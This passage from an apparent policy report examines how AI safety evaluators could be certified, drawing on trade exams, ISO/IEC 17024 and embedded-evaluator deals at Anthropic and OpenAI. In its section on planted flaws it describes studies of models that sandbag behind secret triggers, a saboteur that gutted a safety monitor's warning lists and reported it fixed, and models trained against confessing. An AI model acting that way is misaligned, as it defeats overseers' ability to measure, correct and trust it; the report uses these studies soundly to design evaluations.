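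METR therefore relied mostly on the first step in Anthropic's argument, that the model's abilities are limited, and doubted several of the others. This matters for the next model because that step weakens as models improve. If METR's doubts are justified, Anthropic will have to strengthen the other steps quickly; otherwise, they already support its case.

The comparison is imperfect. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a low rating. METR called its own review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so more time or access might have narrowed the gap. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

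More access did not produce agreement on a related question, however. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. With most of the relevant tests saturated, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged the conclusion inadequately supported. METR received extensive non-public data for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

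METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to combine it. Neither side had overlooked an obvious fact or made an error that an examiner could mark as wrong.

An exam could give candidates the August report and ask whether the risk was low. A candidate who copied Anthropic's argument and one who copied METR's would both get the mark. If the exam then asked which evidence best supported that conclusion and accepted only one answer, it would mark either Anthropic or METR wrong, although they are the two organisations with the most experience with the question.

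### Proposals for certifying evaluators

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors that is much like a trade certificate with endorsements. A foundational tier would cover AI systems, audit methodology and ethics. Holders could add endorsements in capability evaluation, alignment, control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned), information security, cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without the credential could still take part in audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis, and the proposal includes extra training for academics who already have many of the skills.

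The limited roles are sensible because they let a virologist grade answers for a fortnight without sitting an exam in audit methodology. The foundational tier is harder to define. The same paper acknowledges that frontier auditing has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria, so whoever writes the syllabus would have to settle some of them first. Its authors come from many of the organisations that would have to use the credential, though the paper says that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim.

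The best evidence on what practitioners want is an interview study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of auditing, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification. They asked what AI assurance is for, what an outside profession could contribute and what it would need to work well. Assurance is broader than frontier evaluation and includes, for example, checking a hiring tool for bias.

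The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management. They disagreed about how much of each is needed, how to apply them in practice, and who should issue a certificate. Some warned that certification might not make practice consistent enough to improve it. The study recommends separating the skills that all assurance work needs from those that only some of it needs, and certifying people in modular "tracks".

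Fifteen interviews can show which opinions exist but not how common they are. The three areas of agreement are also more relevant to auditing company practice than to testing models. Someone building a cyber range, for example, hardly needs the legal fluency required to check compliance with a statute. The recommendation of tracks is better supported, since Brundage and colleagues reached nearly the same structure by considering only frontier models.

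Chiodo would go further. He told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not cover. If the profession followed this rule strictly, it would need a specialty for every job title at a frontier lab, and another each time a lab reorganised. The rule works better for staffing a team than for dividing a credential into specialties.

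The British government has made the most definite commitment. In its Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap, published on 3 September 2025, it promised to professionalise the field, strengthen skills frameworks, improve information sharing and set up an innovation fund. The accreditation work that followed has covered organisations. UKAS, the national accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Seven firms, including BSI and Schellman, were close to finishing in 2025, and 12 more had applied.

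In that arrangement, UKAS assesses the certification firm, and the firm assesses an AI company's management system. Neither step certifies an individual evaluator. The government does not seem to have published a competency standard for individuals as of December 2026, so anyone who drafts one now could still influence the British version.

### The danger of freezing weak methods

Once a method is in a standard, people have reasons to keep using it whether or not it works. Candidates learn it because it is on the exam. Firms keep using it because a client can't easily fault them for following the standard, and in California an audit that followed a recognised standard can help the developer in court. Developers then learn what evaluators will test. Brundage and colleagues warn of this last effect, an instance of Goodhart's law, in which people who must meet a target aim for the target instead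 of what it was meant to measure. They also point out that traditional standards take years to change, while AI capabilities change within months.

Some practitioners told Groves and colleagues that they wanted the clarity standards bring, but others said standards already constrain their work and its results. For example, a standard written in 2025 could reasonably have required evaluators to use task-based tests of automated research. By the following summer those tests were saturated, so the standard would have required evaluators to collect uninformative scores.

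Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. She also argues that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks the field needs far more concrete evidence before it can have a useful conversation about safety standards, and that outside investigators should spend their time producing it.

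She criticizes standards for what AI companies must do, and a competency standard for evaluators is more modest. A profession can ask its members to handle evidence honestly before it knows what the evidence will show. But her argument still counts against any standard that specifies which measurements prove a model safe.

The usual reply is to certify how evaluators reason and behave, and leave techniques out. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to have durable goals and evolving practices, much as American audit rules define a financial auditor's general responsibilities but leave many procedures to judgement. An evaluator could choose any set-up, for example, but would have to explain why it was adequate. The durable part could also include Cotra's view that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too.

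The reply is mostly right, but it leaves some problems unsolved. A criterion such as "uses appropriate methods" is so general that nobody could fail it. Evaluators also need practical skill, because someone who writes well about uncertainty but can't get an AI agent to use its tools properly will underrate dangerous models. And evaluators can't always disclose their evidence. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about its research. In such cases, a standard could require at most a clear account of what is missing and how much the conclusion depends on it, which METR gave.

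A standard could address the problem of skill by listing current techniques in a separate annex that is replaced every few months. The tasks would change much more slowly. Evaluators will probably still have to decide when they have tried hard enough, whatever tools they are using in 2030.

### A sample standard

The draft below covers model testing and leaves audits of company practice to a separate standard. It applies the Red Seal's 70 per cent rule to five jurisdictions: Canada, the European Union, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. A sub-task is common core if at least four of the five responses are yes. The entries are guesses based on the public work of institutes and firms in each place, and the weights are illustrative. A real exercise would ask evaluators for both.

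| Sub-task | Where evaluators do it | Result | Exam weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns a stated danger into a task for the model | All five | Core | 12% |
| Builds the test environment and checks it for faults | All five | Core | 14% |
| Draws out the model's full ability | All five | Core | 18% |
| Attacks the model's safeguards | All five | Core | 10% |
| Checks whether the model recognised the test | All but Singapore | Core | 8% |
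| Reads transcripts and identifies notable behaviour | All five | Core | 14% |
| Estimates the uncertainty in the results | All five | Core | 10% |
| Reports methods, exclusions and limits on access | All five | Core | 14% |
| Publishes the test plan in advance | UK, US | Not core | – |
| Cyber specialty: designs and runs hardened networks | Singapore, UK, US | Endorsement | – |
| Biology specialty: judges the value of laboratory advice | UK, US | Endorsement | – |
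| Alignment specialty: designs realistic tests for misaligned behaviour | UK, US | Endorsement | – |

The exam weights would be the averages of what the jurisdictions asked for. If Britain and the United States each wanted 25 per cent of the exam to cover drawing out a model's ability, Canada and the EU each wanted 15 per cent, and Singapore wanted 10 per cent, the average would be the 18 per cent in the table.

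The rule produces a common core with specialties around it, which is roughly what Brundage and colleagues and the Ada Lovelace study recommend. The common exam would leave out biology, much as the plumbing exam leaves out fire protection, though both are real work. But governments care about biological risk more than almost anything else on the list, so biology would need its own endorsement.

With so few jurisdictions, a single answer can change the result. If Canadian evaluators said they don't check whether models recognise tests, the sub-task would drop to three out of five and leave the core. If Canada didn't respond, cyber work would rise from three out of five to three out of four, or 75 per cent, and every candidate would have to learn to design hardened networks. The rule also weights each jurisdiction equally, so a country with a handful of evaluators counts for as much as Britain.

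In the Red Seal's layout, each sub-task would have performance criteria. For drawing out a model's full ability, they might require that the evaluator:

- records every set-up she tried, with its tools, instructions, budget and result;
- checks whether more time or more attempts still raise the score;
- justifies her stopping point by reference to the attacker or accident that the test represents;
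- describes a failure as a failure of the set-ups she tried.

These criteria don't specify a technique, but a candidate can still clearly fail them. Someone who ran one prompt ten times and wrote that the model was incapable would fail the second and fourth criteria, and very likely the third.

A more serious weakness is that the 70 per cent rule is based on whether people do a task, not on whether they agree on how to do it well. Carpenters or plumbers who do the same task usually do agree. In this draft, however, the sub-task with the largest weight is also one of the most disputed. The rule also excludes publishing the test plan in advance, because too few evaluators seem to do it, even though they broadly accept the principle.

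The sponsors could add a test of whether evaluators agree before writing any exam questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring audit quality partly by whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and the same measure would work for sub-tasks. A dozen experienced evaluators would each receive the complete record of a past evaluation and answer questions about it independently. Candidates could then be marked on their answers where nearly all the evaluators agreed, and only on their reasons where the evaluators split.

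Zero Energy would be good material for a first trial. The evaluators would probably agree that the faulty router setting belonged in the report, but they might well disagree about whether the network counts as hardened.

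## Examining evaluators and keeping the credential current

The Red Seal exam is a four-hour multiple-choice test, and the seal does not expire. Neither would suit AI safety evaluators. Tradespeople take the exam after years of work that a province has checked, so the exam only has to test what they know. Evaluators have no such record, and an AI model can supply good answers to many written questions. They would therefore need a practical exam, and making one fair takes a lot of material. Their credential would also have to expire sooner than most certificates do.

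### How tradespeople build an exam

According to the Red Seal Program's *Red Seal Interprovincial Examination Development Process*, provinces and territories nominate working tradespeople and instructors, who write a bank of questions at a national workshop. A second group edits the questions for accuracy and clarity. Bilingual tradespeople then check that the French and English versions match, and provincial and territorial committees review the finished exams. The bank has enough questions for several versions of the exam, and the programme forbids anyone to disclose them.

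Each Red Seal exam question has four options and one correct answer, so marking requires no judgement. The Red Seal Program's *Red Seal Exam Preparation Guide* gives the pass mark as 70 per cent. Written trade exams in Nova Scotia have 100 to 150 questions, according to the Nova Scotia Apprenticeship Agency's *Preparing for a Trades Exam*. British Columbia scans every answer sheet twice and marks it by computer, and SkilledTradesBC's *Exam Results* explains that 69.5 per cent rounds up to a pass.

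On a 100-question exam with four options per question, a candidate who knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40 blindly will get about ten of those right and score about 70.

Some questions test facts, some test procedures or calculations, and others ask the candidate to diagnose a problem. The guide illustrates all three with a recipe for crisped rice treats. One question describes a pan that is too hot and asks what will happen to the treats. An equivalent for evaluators might describe a hacking test in which the network failed halfway through a run and ask how to report that run. This would test a real skill, but not whether the candidate would have noticed the failure in thousands of lines of logs.

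In the trades, the years of work before the exam cover most of that gap. The Red Seal Program's *Red Seal Brochure* says candidates can qualify for the exam by finishing an apprenticeship, already holding a provincial certificate, or proving enough time and experience in the trade. Alberta verifies uncertified candidates' work history and assesses their practical skills before they take the exam, according to the Government of Alberta's *Become Certified*. Nova Scotia expects apprentices to learn 85 per cent of their trade on the job. A carpenter who passes the multiple-choice exam has therefore also given other evidence that she can build a wall. If the sponsors of an evaluator credential copied the exam without the years of checked work, they would leave out the more important part.

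### Validity, reliability and ISO/IEC 17024

An exam is valid if it measures what its sponsors want it to. It is reliable if a candidate would get about the same score on another day, with another version of the exam or from another examiner. An exam can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is consistent but wrong. Machine marking makes a trade exam very reliable, but its validity depends on whether people who answer well also work well.

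Standard setting means choosing the pass mark. In one common method, a panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just good enough and estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. If the estimates for three questions are 90, 60 and 45 per cent, the pass mark is their average, 65 per cent. Master plumbers can base their estimates on the many barely competent plumbers they have met, but a panel of evaluators would mostly be guessing, because their field is too young and too small for them to have seen many people at the borderline.

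ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for bodies that certify people. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), appeared in March and replaced one from 2012. The Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Conformity assessment* (2022) reproduces the 2012 text, which requires a certification body to:

- be a legal entity that others can hold responsible for its certificates;
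- make its own decisions on who passes, without delegating them;
- keep looking for threats to its impartiality and deal with conflicts of interest;
- give employers, certified people and other interested parties a balanced say;
- have enough money to run the scheme and cover its liabilities;
- admit candidates without undue financial conditions or a membership requirement.

The new edition of ISO/IEC 17024 keeps the sections on legal status, decisions, impartiality and finance, and adds requirements for using AI in certification. It also has sections on security, appeals, complaints and recertification. *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, published by Ireland's accreditation board (INAB), treats recertification as integral to the standard and describes the original certificate as limited to three years. Examiners may use written, oral, practical or observational methods, or any other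 reliable and objective method.

The last requirement on the list would be hard for a small field to meet. If only 50 people a year sat the exam, the fee could reach $12,000 under the earlier cost assumptions, and a rejected freelancer could reasonably call that an undue financial condition. A group of testing organisations also could not reserve the credential for their own staff.

The standard fits the Red Seal's structure quite well, because it separates the scheme owner, which develops and maintains the scheme, from the certification body, which decides who has met it. In Canada, the CCDA is roughly the scheme owner and the provinces are the certification bodies. An evaluator credential could likewise have one international scheme owner and several national certification bodies, but each national body would have to meet the standard's requirements itself.

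### Personal AI certificates already on sale

At least one certificate for AI auditors is already accredited under ISO/IEC 17024. TRECCERT, a private certification body, announced that ANAB, an American accreditor, had accredited its certificates for lead implementers and lead auditors of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. TRECCERT calls this the first such accreditation in the world. Candidates can take the exam at home under remote supervision, and the standard price is €699.

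An ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor checks how a company manages AI and can qualify without ever having tested a model. This qualification is relevant to audits of company practice, though the standard applies to a bank with a chatbot as much as to a frontier developer.

Two security certificates are closer to model testing. OffSec's *AI-300* course, which starts at $1,749, leads to the OSAI+ certificate in attacking AI systems. EC-Council's COASP combines 65 multiple-choice questions with five practical labs, according to *COASP vs OSAI+ (AI-300) The Complete 2026 Guide to AI Security Certifications*, a comparison by the training company Securium Academy. Both certificates cover the security of products and networks that contain AI. Some of those skills, such as making a company's AI agent leak its files, carry over to safeguard testing. But a tester who has them may not know how to measure whether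 a model could help someone grow a virus, or whether it is deliberately failing a test.

None of the three certificates seems to cover frontier evaluation as a whole. But they show that a private body can examine people in this area, charge a moderate fee and obtain outside accreditation without waiting for a government.

### A written test, a practical task or a portfolio

| | Written test | Practical task | Reviewed portfolio |
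|---|---|---|---|
| What the candidate does | Answers questions on design, statistics and reporting | Investigates a model or network and reports the findings | Submits past evaluations and defends them in an interview |
| What it shows best | Knowledge on which evaluators agree | Ability to do the work | Judgement over months of real work |
| Main weakness | AI can supply the answers | Few items, so luck matters | The candidate's own share of the work is unclear |
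| Marking | By machine | Mostly against a known answer | By expert opinion |

A portfolio seems a natural choice for people who already do the job, though newcomers won't have one. It resembles the route by which experienced tradespeople qualify, and it would not take a senior evaluator away from testing for long. However, evaluators work in teams. The Zero Energy report discloses the faulty router setting, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether a particular applicant spotted the fault. An interviewer could ask, and a supervisor could confirm the answer. Much of the best work is also confidential, so applicants from the organisations with the deepest access might have the least to show.

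Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks, have relied on practical exams for years. Candidates for OSCP+, a general certificate, get 23 hours and 45 minutes to attack a small simulated network. OffSec, which issues the certificate, sets no prerequisites, so anyone who passes gets it. By contrast, a province has to accept a Red Seal candidate's experience before she can write the exam.

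The OSAI+ exam has ten machines. OffSec made two of them deliberately secure, so candidates can lose time trying to break into them. The other eight are worth 100 points in total, and candidates need 75 to pass. Candidates have 24 hours to attack the machines and another 24 to write a report that a competent reader could follow step by step to repeat every attack. Poor documentation can reduce the points for a machine to zero. It would be sensible for a safety evaluator credential to copy this rule, because people can't use an evaluation they can't check.

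Six of the eight machines form two chains of three, in which breaking into one machine makes it possible to attack the next. OffSec's points scheme implies that each chain is worth at least 35 points, so a candidate who gets stuck on the first machine of either chain will probably fail, however good she is at attacking the later ones. Realistic tasks often have this fault because real break-ins are also chains.

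### Finding a flaw that someone planted

AI researchers have developed a practical exercise that suits evaluators better. One team trains a hidden flaw into a model, and another team has to find it. The examiners know the right answer, which they never do with a real model.

The hardest published example is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and two partners of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them underperformed unless their input contained a secret trigger. The other three were benign, but two of them had odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, which the red team had added to attract suspicion. A "blue team" of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

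After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and recommended deploying only Cedar, which was sandbagging on nearly everything. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes.

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. A single worked example revealed Cedar's real ability, and the team correctly identified Cedar as a sandbagger. The team also cleared one benign model but reversed its earlier correct verdict on the other sandbagger. It classified two of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have averaged two and a half.

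An easier exercise had the opposite result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment. When one had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it emptied the lists of warning signs the monitor looked for and reported the problem fixed. An AI agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations, either per model or in total. Bowman then had two hours with the results and classified all five models correctly.

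The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but averaging the results over thousands of conversations hid them. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

An examiner could produce many models with planted behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 from one open model by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. When they had an AI agent look for the planted behaviours, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and 58 per cent with the best extra tool.

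The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviours. With the best tool, it found up to 86.6 per cent of those planted by training the model on documents about them. The tool helped little when the researchers had trained the model on example conversations and then trained it hard against confessing. Two exams with the same list of flaws could therefore differ greatly in difficulty, so the sponsors would have to try out every model on working evaluators before using it in an exam.

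Tools also suited some flaws and not others. With ordinary chat alone, the agent detected a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but adding a set of ready-made test conversations reduced that to 37. For a planted habit of deferring to users, the same addition raised the count from 17 to 41. An exam that mostly used one kind of flaw would reward candidates who happened to favour the technique suited to it.

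The published models would make a poor exam because anyone can study them. Sheshadri and colleagues also allowed the agent ten guesses per model and counted a success if any was right. Under that rule, a candidate who memorised the 14 behaviours and named the same ten every time, without looking at a model, would succeed 71 per cent of the time.

### How many flaws an exam needs

Suppose an exam has ten planted flaws and candidates must find at least seven to pass. A candidate's detection rate, p, is the share of flaws like these she would find in the long run. If finding one flaw doesn't affect her chance of finding another, her chance of finding exactly k out of n flaws is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k flaws from n.

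A candidate who finds 60 per cent of flaws on average has a 21.5 per cent chance of finding exactly seven, 12.1 per cent for eight, 4.0 for nine and 0.6 for all ten. She passes about 38 per cent of the time, although her true rate is well below the pass mark. The second exam in the table has forty flaws and the same 70 per cent pass mark.

| Detection rate | Chance of passing with 10 flaws | Chance of passing with 40 flaws |
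|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | Under 1% |
| 60% | 38% | 13% |
| 70% | 65% | 58% |
| 80% | 88% | 96% |

The 50 per cent row also applies to a candidate who guesses by coin toss whether each model is a saboteur. With ten models, about one in six such candidates would earn the credential. Asking candidates to name the flaw, with one guess per model, would mostly solve this.

Retakes make the short exam worse. A candidate with a 60 per cent detection rate who sits it three times has a 76 per cent chance of passing at least once, compared with 34 per cent for the longer exam.

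Finding forty flaws takes a lot of time, though. At Bowman's pace of five models in two hours, it would take a candidate 16 hours, which is manageable over two days. At the pace of the sandbagging game's first phase, it would take 1,280 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. So a practical exam can use many obvious flaws, which give a steadier score, or a few subtle ones, which are closer to what worries governments.

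The calculation also overstates the benefit of the longer exam. If the examiners plant all forty flaws by the same method, a candidate whose favourite technique finds one will probably find most of the others, so the exam will be only about as informative as one with far fewer flaws.

Examiners could create more test items with little extra effort by planting mistakes in evaluations as well as in models. A candidate could receive the records of a finished test containing a wrong network setting, a leaked answer, a run that crashed and a conclusion that the data don't support. Each mistake takes minutes to find. Thirty such mistakes and ten flawed models would make a reasonable exam of two or three days, and would cover more of the sample standard than either type alone.

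The marking rule also needs care, because it can reward candidates for misstating their probabilities. To win the sandbagging game, the blue team had to give every sandbagger at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging and every benign model no more than 50 per cent. In the second phase it gave two models 49 per cent each and was right about one of them. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated some of its probabilities. An exam could instead deduct the squared error of each stated probability, so that candidates would do best on average by stating what they believe.

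### Marking answers that experts dispute

Unlike questions about a planted flaw, many of an evaluator's decisions have no right answer. The best available estimate of how far experienced people agree on such questions comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which AI safety researchers scored research proposals from one to five. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

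Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one pair of researchers' preferences with the other pair's. Before discussion, the pairs agreed on which proposal was better 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent among revised preferences held with strong confidence. In the final set of 92 comparisons, which includes only cases where the two scores were at least two points apart, estimated agreement was 77 per cent. It was 83 per cent on the 50 comparisons for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

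Suppose the examiners turned ten such comparisons into exam questions and required seven correct answers. If another expert matches the answer key 77 per cent of the time, about 18 per cent of equally good experts would fail. If the examiners skipped the discussion and filtering, and agreement fell to 53 per cent, 77 per cent of those experts would fail.

Proposals are probably harder to judge than evaluation reports, since a proposal's merits depend on work that nobody has done yet. The raters may also have been hurried. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* worked out that the raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Some of the disagreements arose because one person had misread the text. Agreement among evaluators with a full day and a complete test record might be much higher.

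The study's method is useful even if its numbers don't apply here. Examiners could answer each draft question alone, discuss it, answer again and state their confidence, and then discard the questions they still disagree on. But this would leave only the easy questions, and an exam made of those would barely test how a candidate handles a case like Anthropic's risk report, on which METR and the company disagreed.

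For those cases, the candidate could write a short judgement and defend it to two examiners who hold different views. They would mark whether she found the important evidence, represented the other side fairly and said what would change her mind. The examiners will sometimes disagree about these marks too, so this part should probably count for a small share of the total, with a third examiner for borderline candidates.

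### Candidates who use AI

If candidates can consult an AI model, a written test measures little more than whether they can copy. Some evidence for this comes from a selection test in which applicants to MATS, a research fellowship, assessed a hypothetical research direction in writing. MATS's unsigned analysis, *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, reports that 24 of the 393 people who took the test were flagged for misusing AI. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 average for applicants in the top grade.

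Even apart from them, the test was a weak predictor. A randomly chosen applicant whom the mentors ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked applicant about 63 per cent of the time. Mentors' rankings are an imperfect measure of ability, and the mentors ranked few of the flagged applicants, perhaps because they knew about the misuse. But the scores alone would not have identified those 24 people, and others may have gone undetected.

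OffSec allows notes and online resources in its OSCP+ exam but bars AI chatbots. In its OSAI+ exam, it "strongly" encourages candidates to use AI chatbots and warns that those who refuse will find the exam extremely hard. It supervises both exams remotely.

Evaluators use AI at work, so a practical exam that banned it would test an obsolete way of working. But if the exam allows AI, an agent might pass without the candidate's help. The agent in AuditBench ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A candidate who merely submitted the work of an agent that found 58 per cent of flaws would pass the ten-flaw exam about one time in three, and current models would presumably do better.

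The examiners could respond by giving every candidate the same report from an agent and marking what each adds to it. In Bowman's two hours, for example, the agent's report exposed one saboteur and he found two more. The examiners would have to run the latest agents on each exam beforehand and remove any flaw the agents find unaided. They should also give everyone the same models and computing budget. Otherwise an employee of a rich lab could buy a better score than a freelancer.

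A short supervised test without AI would still be worth having. An evaluator who doesn't understand why ten failed attempts don't prove that a model can't do a task will not notice when her AI assistant makes that mistake. An hour would be enough, and the test could use the Red Seal's multiple-choice format almost unchanged.

### How a credential goes out of date

A Red Seal is valid for life, even in provinces where the certificate that carries it expires. The Government of Alberta's *Working in Alberta with an Expired Out-of-Province Trade Credential Policy* lets people with an expired certificate from another province work in Alberta without further training or exams if the certificate has a Red Seal. Without the seal, they cannot work in a trade with restricted activities. In this one situation, the seal has a practical effect that the CFTA does not give it.

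The standards behind the exams change slowly. The Red Seal Program's *E-blast* describes consultations to revise them "on a regular basis" but gives no interval. Notices in SkilledTradesBC's *Program Standards* show how long a revision can take.

| Trade | Previous standard | New standard | Notice of matching exams in British Columbia | Years from previous standard to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
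| Heavy duty equipment technician | 2014 | 2023 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Ironworker (reinforcing) | 2015 | 2025 | June 2026 | 11 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning mechanic | 2017 | 2024 | May 2026 | 9 |

Even the one to three years between a new standard and its exams would be too long for AI evaluation. In 2026, models took less than eight months to progress from the AI Security Institute's weakly defended network to its hardened one.

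The trades have a faster way to update part of an exam. Electricians consult the Canadian Electrical Code during their exam, and British Columbia began supplying the 2018 edition in September 2019 without waiting for a new occupational standard. Examiners of evaluators could likewise supply the latest version of the standard's annex of current techniques during the exam.

### Expiry, continuing education and retesting

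Updating the exam doesn't affect people who passed an earlier version. The simplest remedy is a fixed expiry date, which costs almost nothing to run and which a buyer can easily check. But expiry alone only removes people from the list, so the sponsors also have to decide how holders can renew.

The easiest way to renew is through continuing education, where holders attend courses or conferences and report their hours. This is a poor test of current skill, because a person can attend a talk on a new technique and never try it, and someone who evaluates a new model every fortnight hardly needs the talk. For evaluators who work regularly, a recent report, with a supervisor confirming their part in it, would be better evidence and no harder to produce.

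Retesting is the only option that shows whether someone can still do the work. It would also ease the shortage of candidates. In the earlier example of a 400-person field, 200 people sat the first exam and 100 newcomers sat the second. If the 200 had to requalify each year, the second sitting would have 300 candidates, which is the CCDA's threshold.

But an unreliable exam does more harm when people have to retake it. A good evaluator who detects 80 per cent of flaws has an 88 per cent chance of passing the ten-flaw exam each time. Over five annual retests, she has a 47 per cent chance of failing at least once. With forty flaws, that chance falls to 20 per cent, which is still high for someone whose job may depend on the result.

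OffSec pairs a lifetime credential with one that expires, which would suit evaluators well. The "+" in OSCP+ lapses after three years unless the holder passes a recertification exam or completes a programme of continuing education, but OffSec says that people who let it lapse keep the plain OSCP for life. An evaluator credential could likewise have a lasting part for statistics, test design and reporting, and a dated mark for current technique. To meet ISO/IEC 17024, the lasting part would probably also need renewal every few years, but a work record should be enough for that. The dated mark might read "2027" and last a year, so that a hospital hiring an evaluator in 2029 could see how old her practical test was.

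Holders who failed the annual practical could keep the mark for three months and retake the test with new flaws. Someone with an 80 per cent detection rate would then have about a 7 per cent chance of losing the mark over five years, even with the ten-flaw exam. The retake would also help holders who should lose the mark. Someone whose detection rate had slipped to 60 per cent would have about a 62 per cent chance of keeping it in any given year.

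## Independence, access and the accreditation of firms

An evaluator who has passed the practical exam can still write a misleading report. The exam shows that she can find flaws in a model, but not who paid for the evaluation, what the developer let her see, whether she could publish her findings, or whether her colleagues had the skills she lacked. These conditions can vary a lot even for one organisation. METR, for example, has agreements to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, on quite different terms.

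Security depends partly on the evaluator's employer. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to METR's account for public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A firm whose staff can read a frontier developer's secrets is an obvious target, and certifying the staff does not secure the firm's servers.

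### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff "employee-like" access. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

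These terms are better than those for METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, which Anthropic could have vetoed. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can presumably dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected in September that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

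A personal credential would have changed very little here. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should not hold equity in the company. Anthropic had already worked with METR on several reviews and didn't need a certificate to judge its expertise, though a certificate might have reassured readers who had never heard of METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face is also in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, and its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

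Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

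On the day of that announcement, more than 100 researchers and practitioners published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer, a condition that Accenture almost certainly fails. Even if all of Accenture's evaluators passed an exam, the firm would still have an interest in the reputation of a product it uses on a large scale.

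Accenture has one advantage over a small nonprofit in that it can afford to lose Anthropic as a client. Its revenue is around $70 billion a year, so even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, it would equal about 1.4 per cent of one year's revenue.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. The table combines terms from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

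| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
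| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

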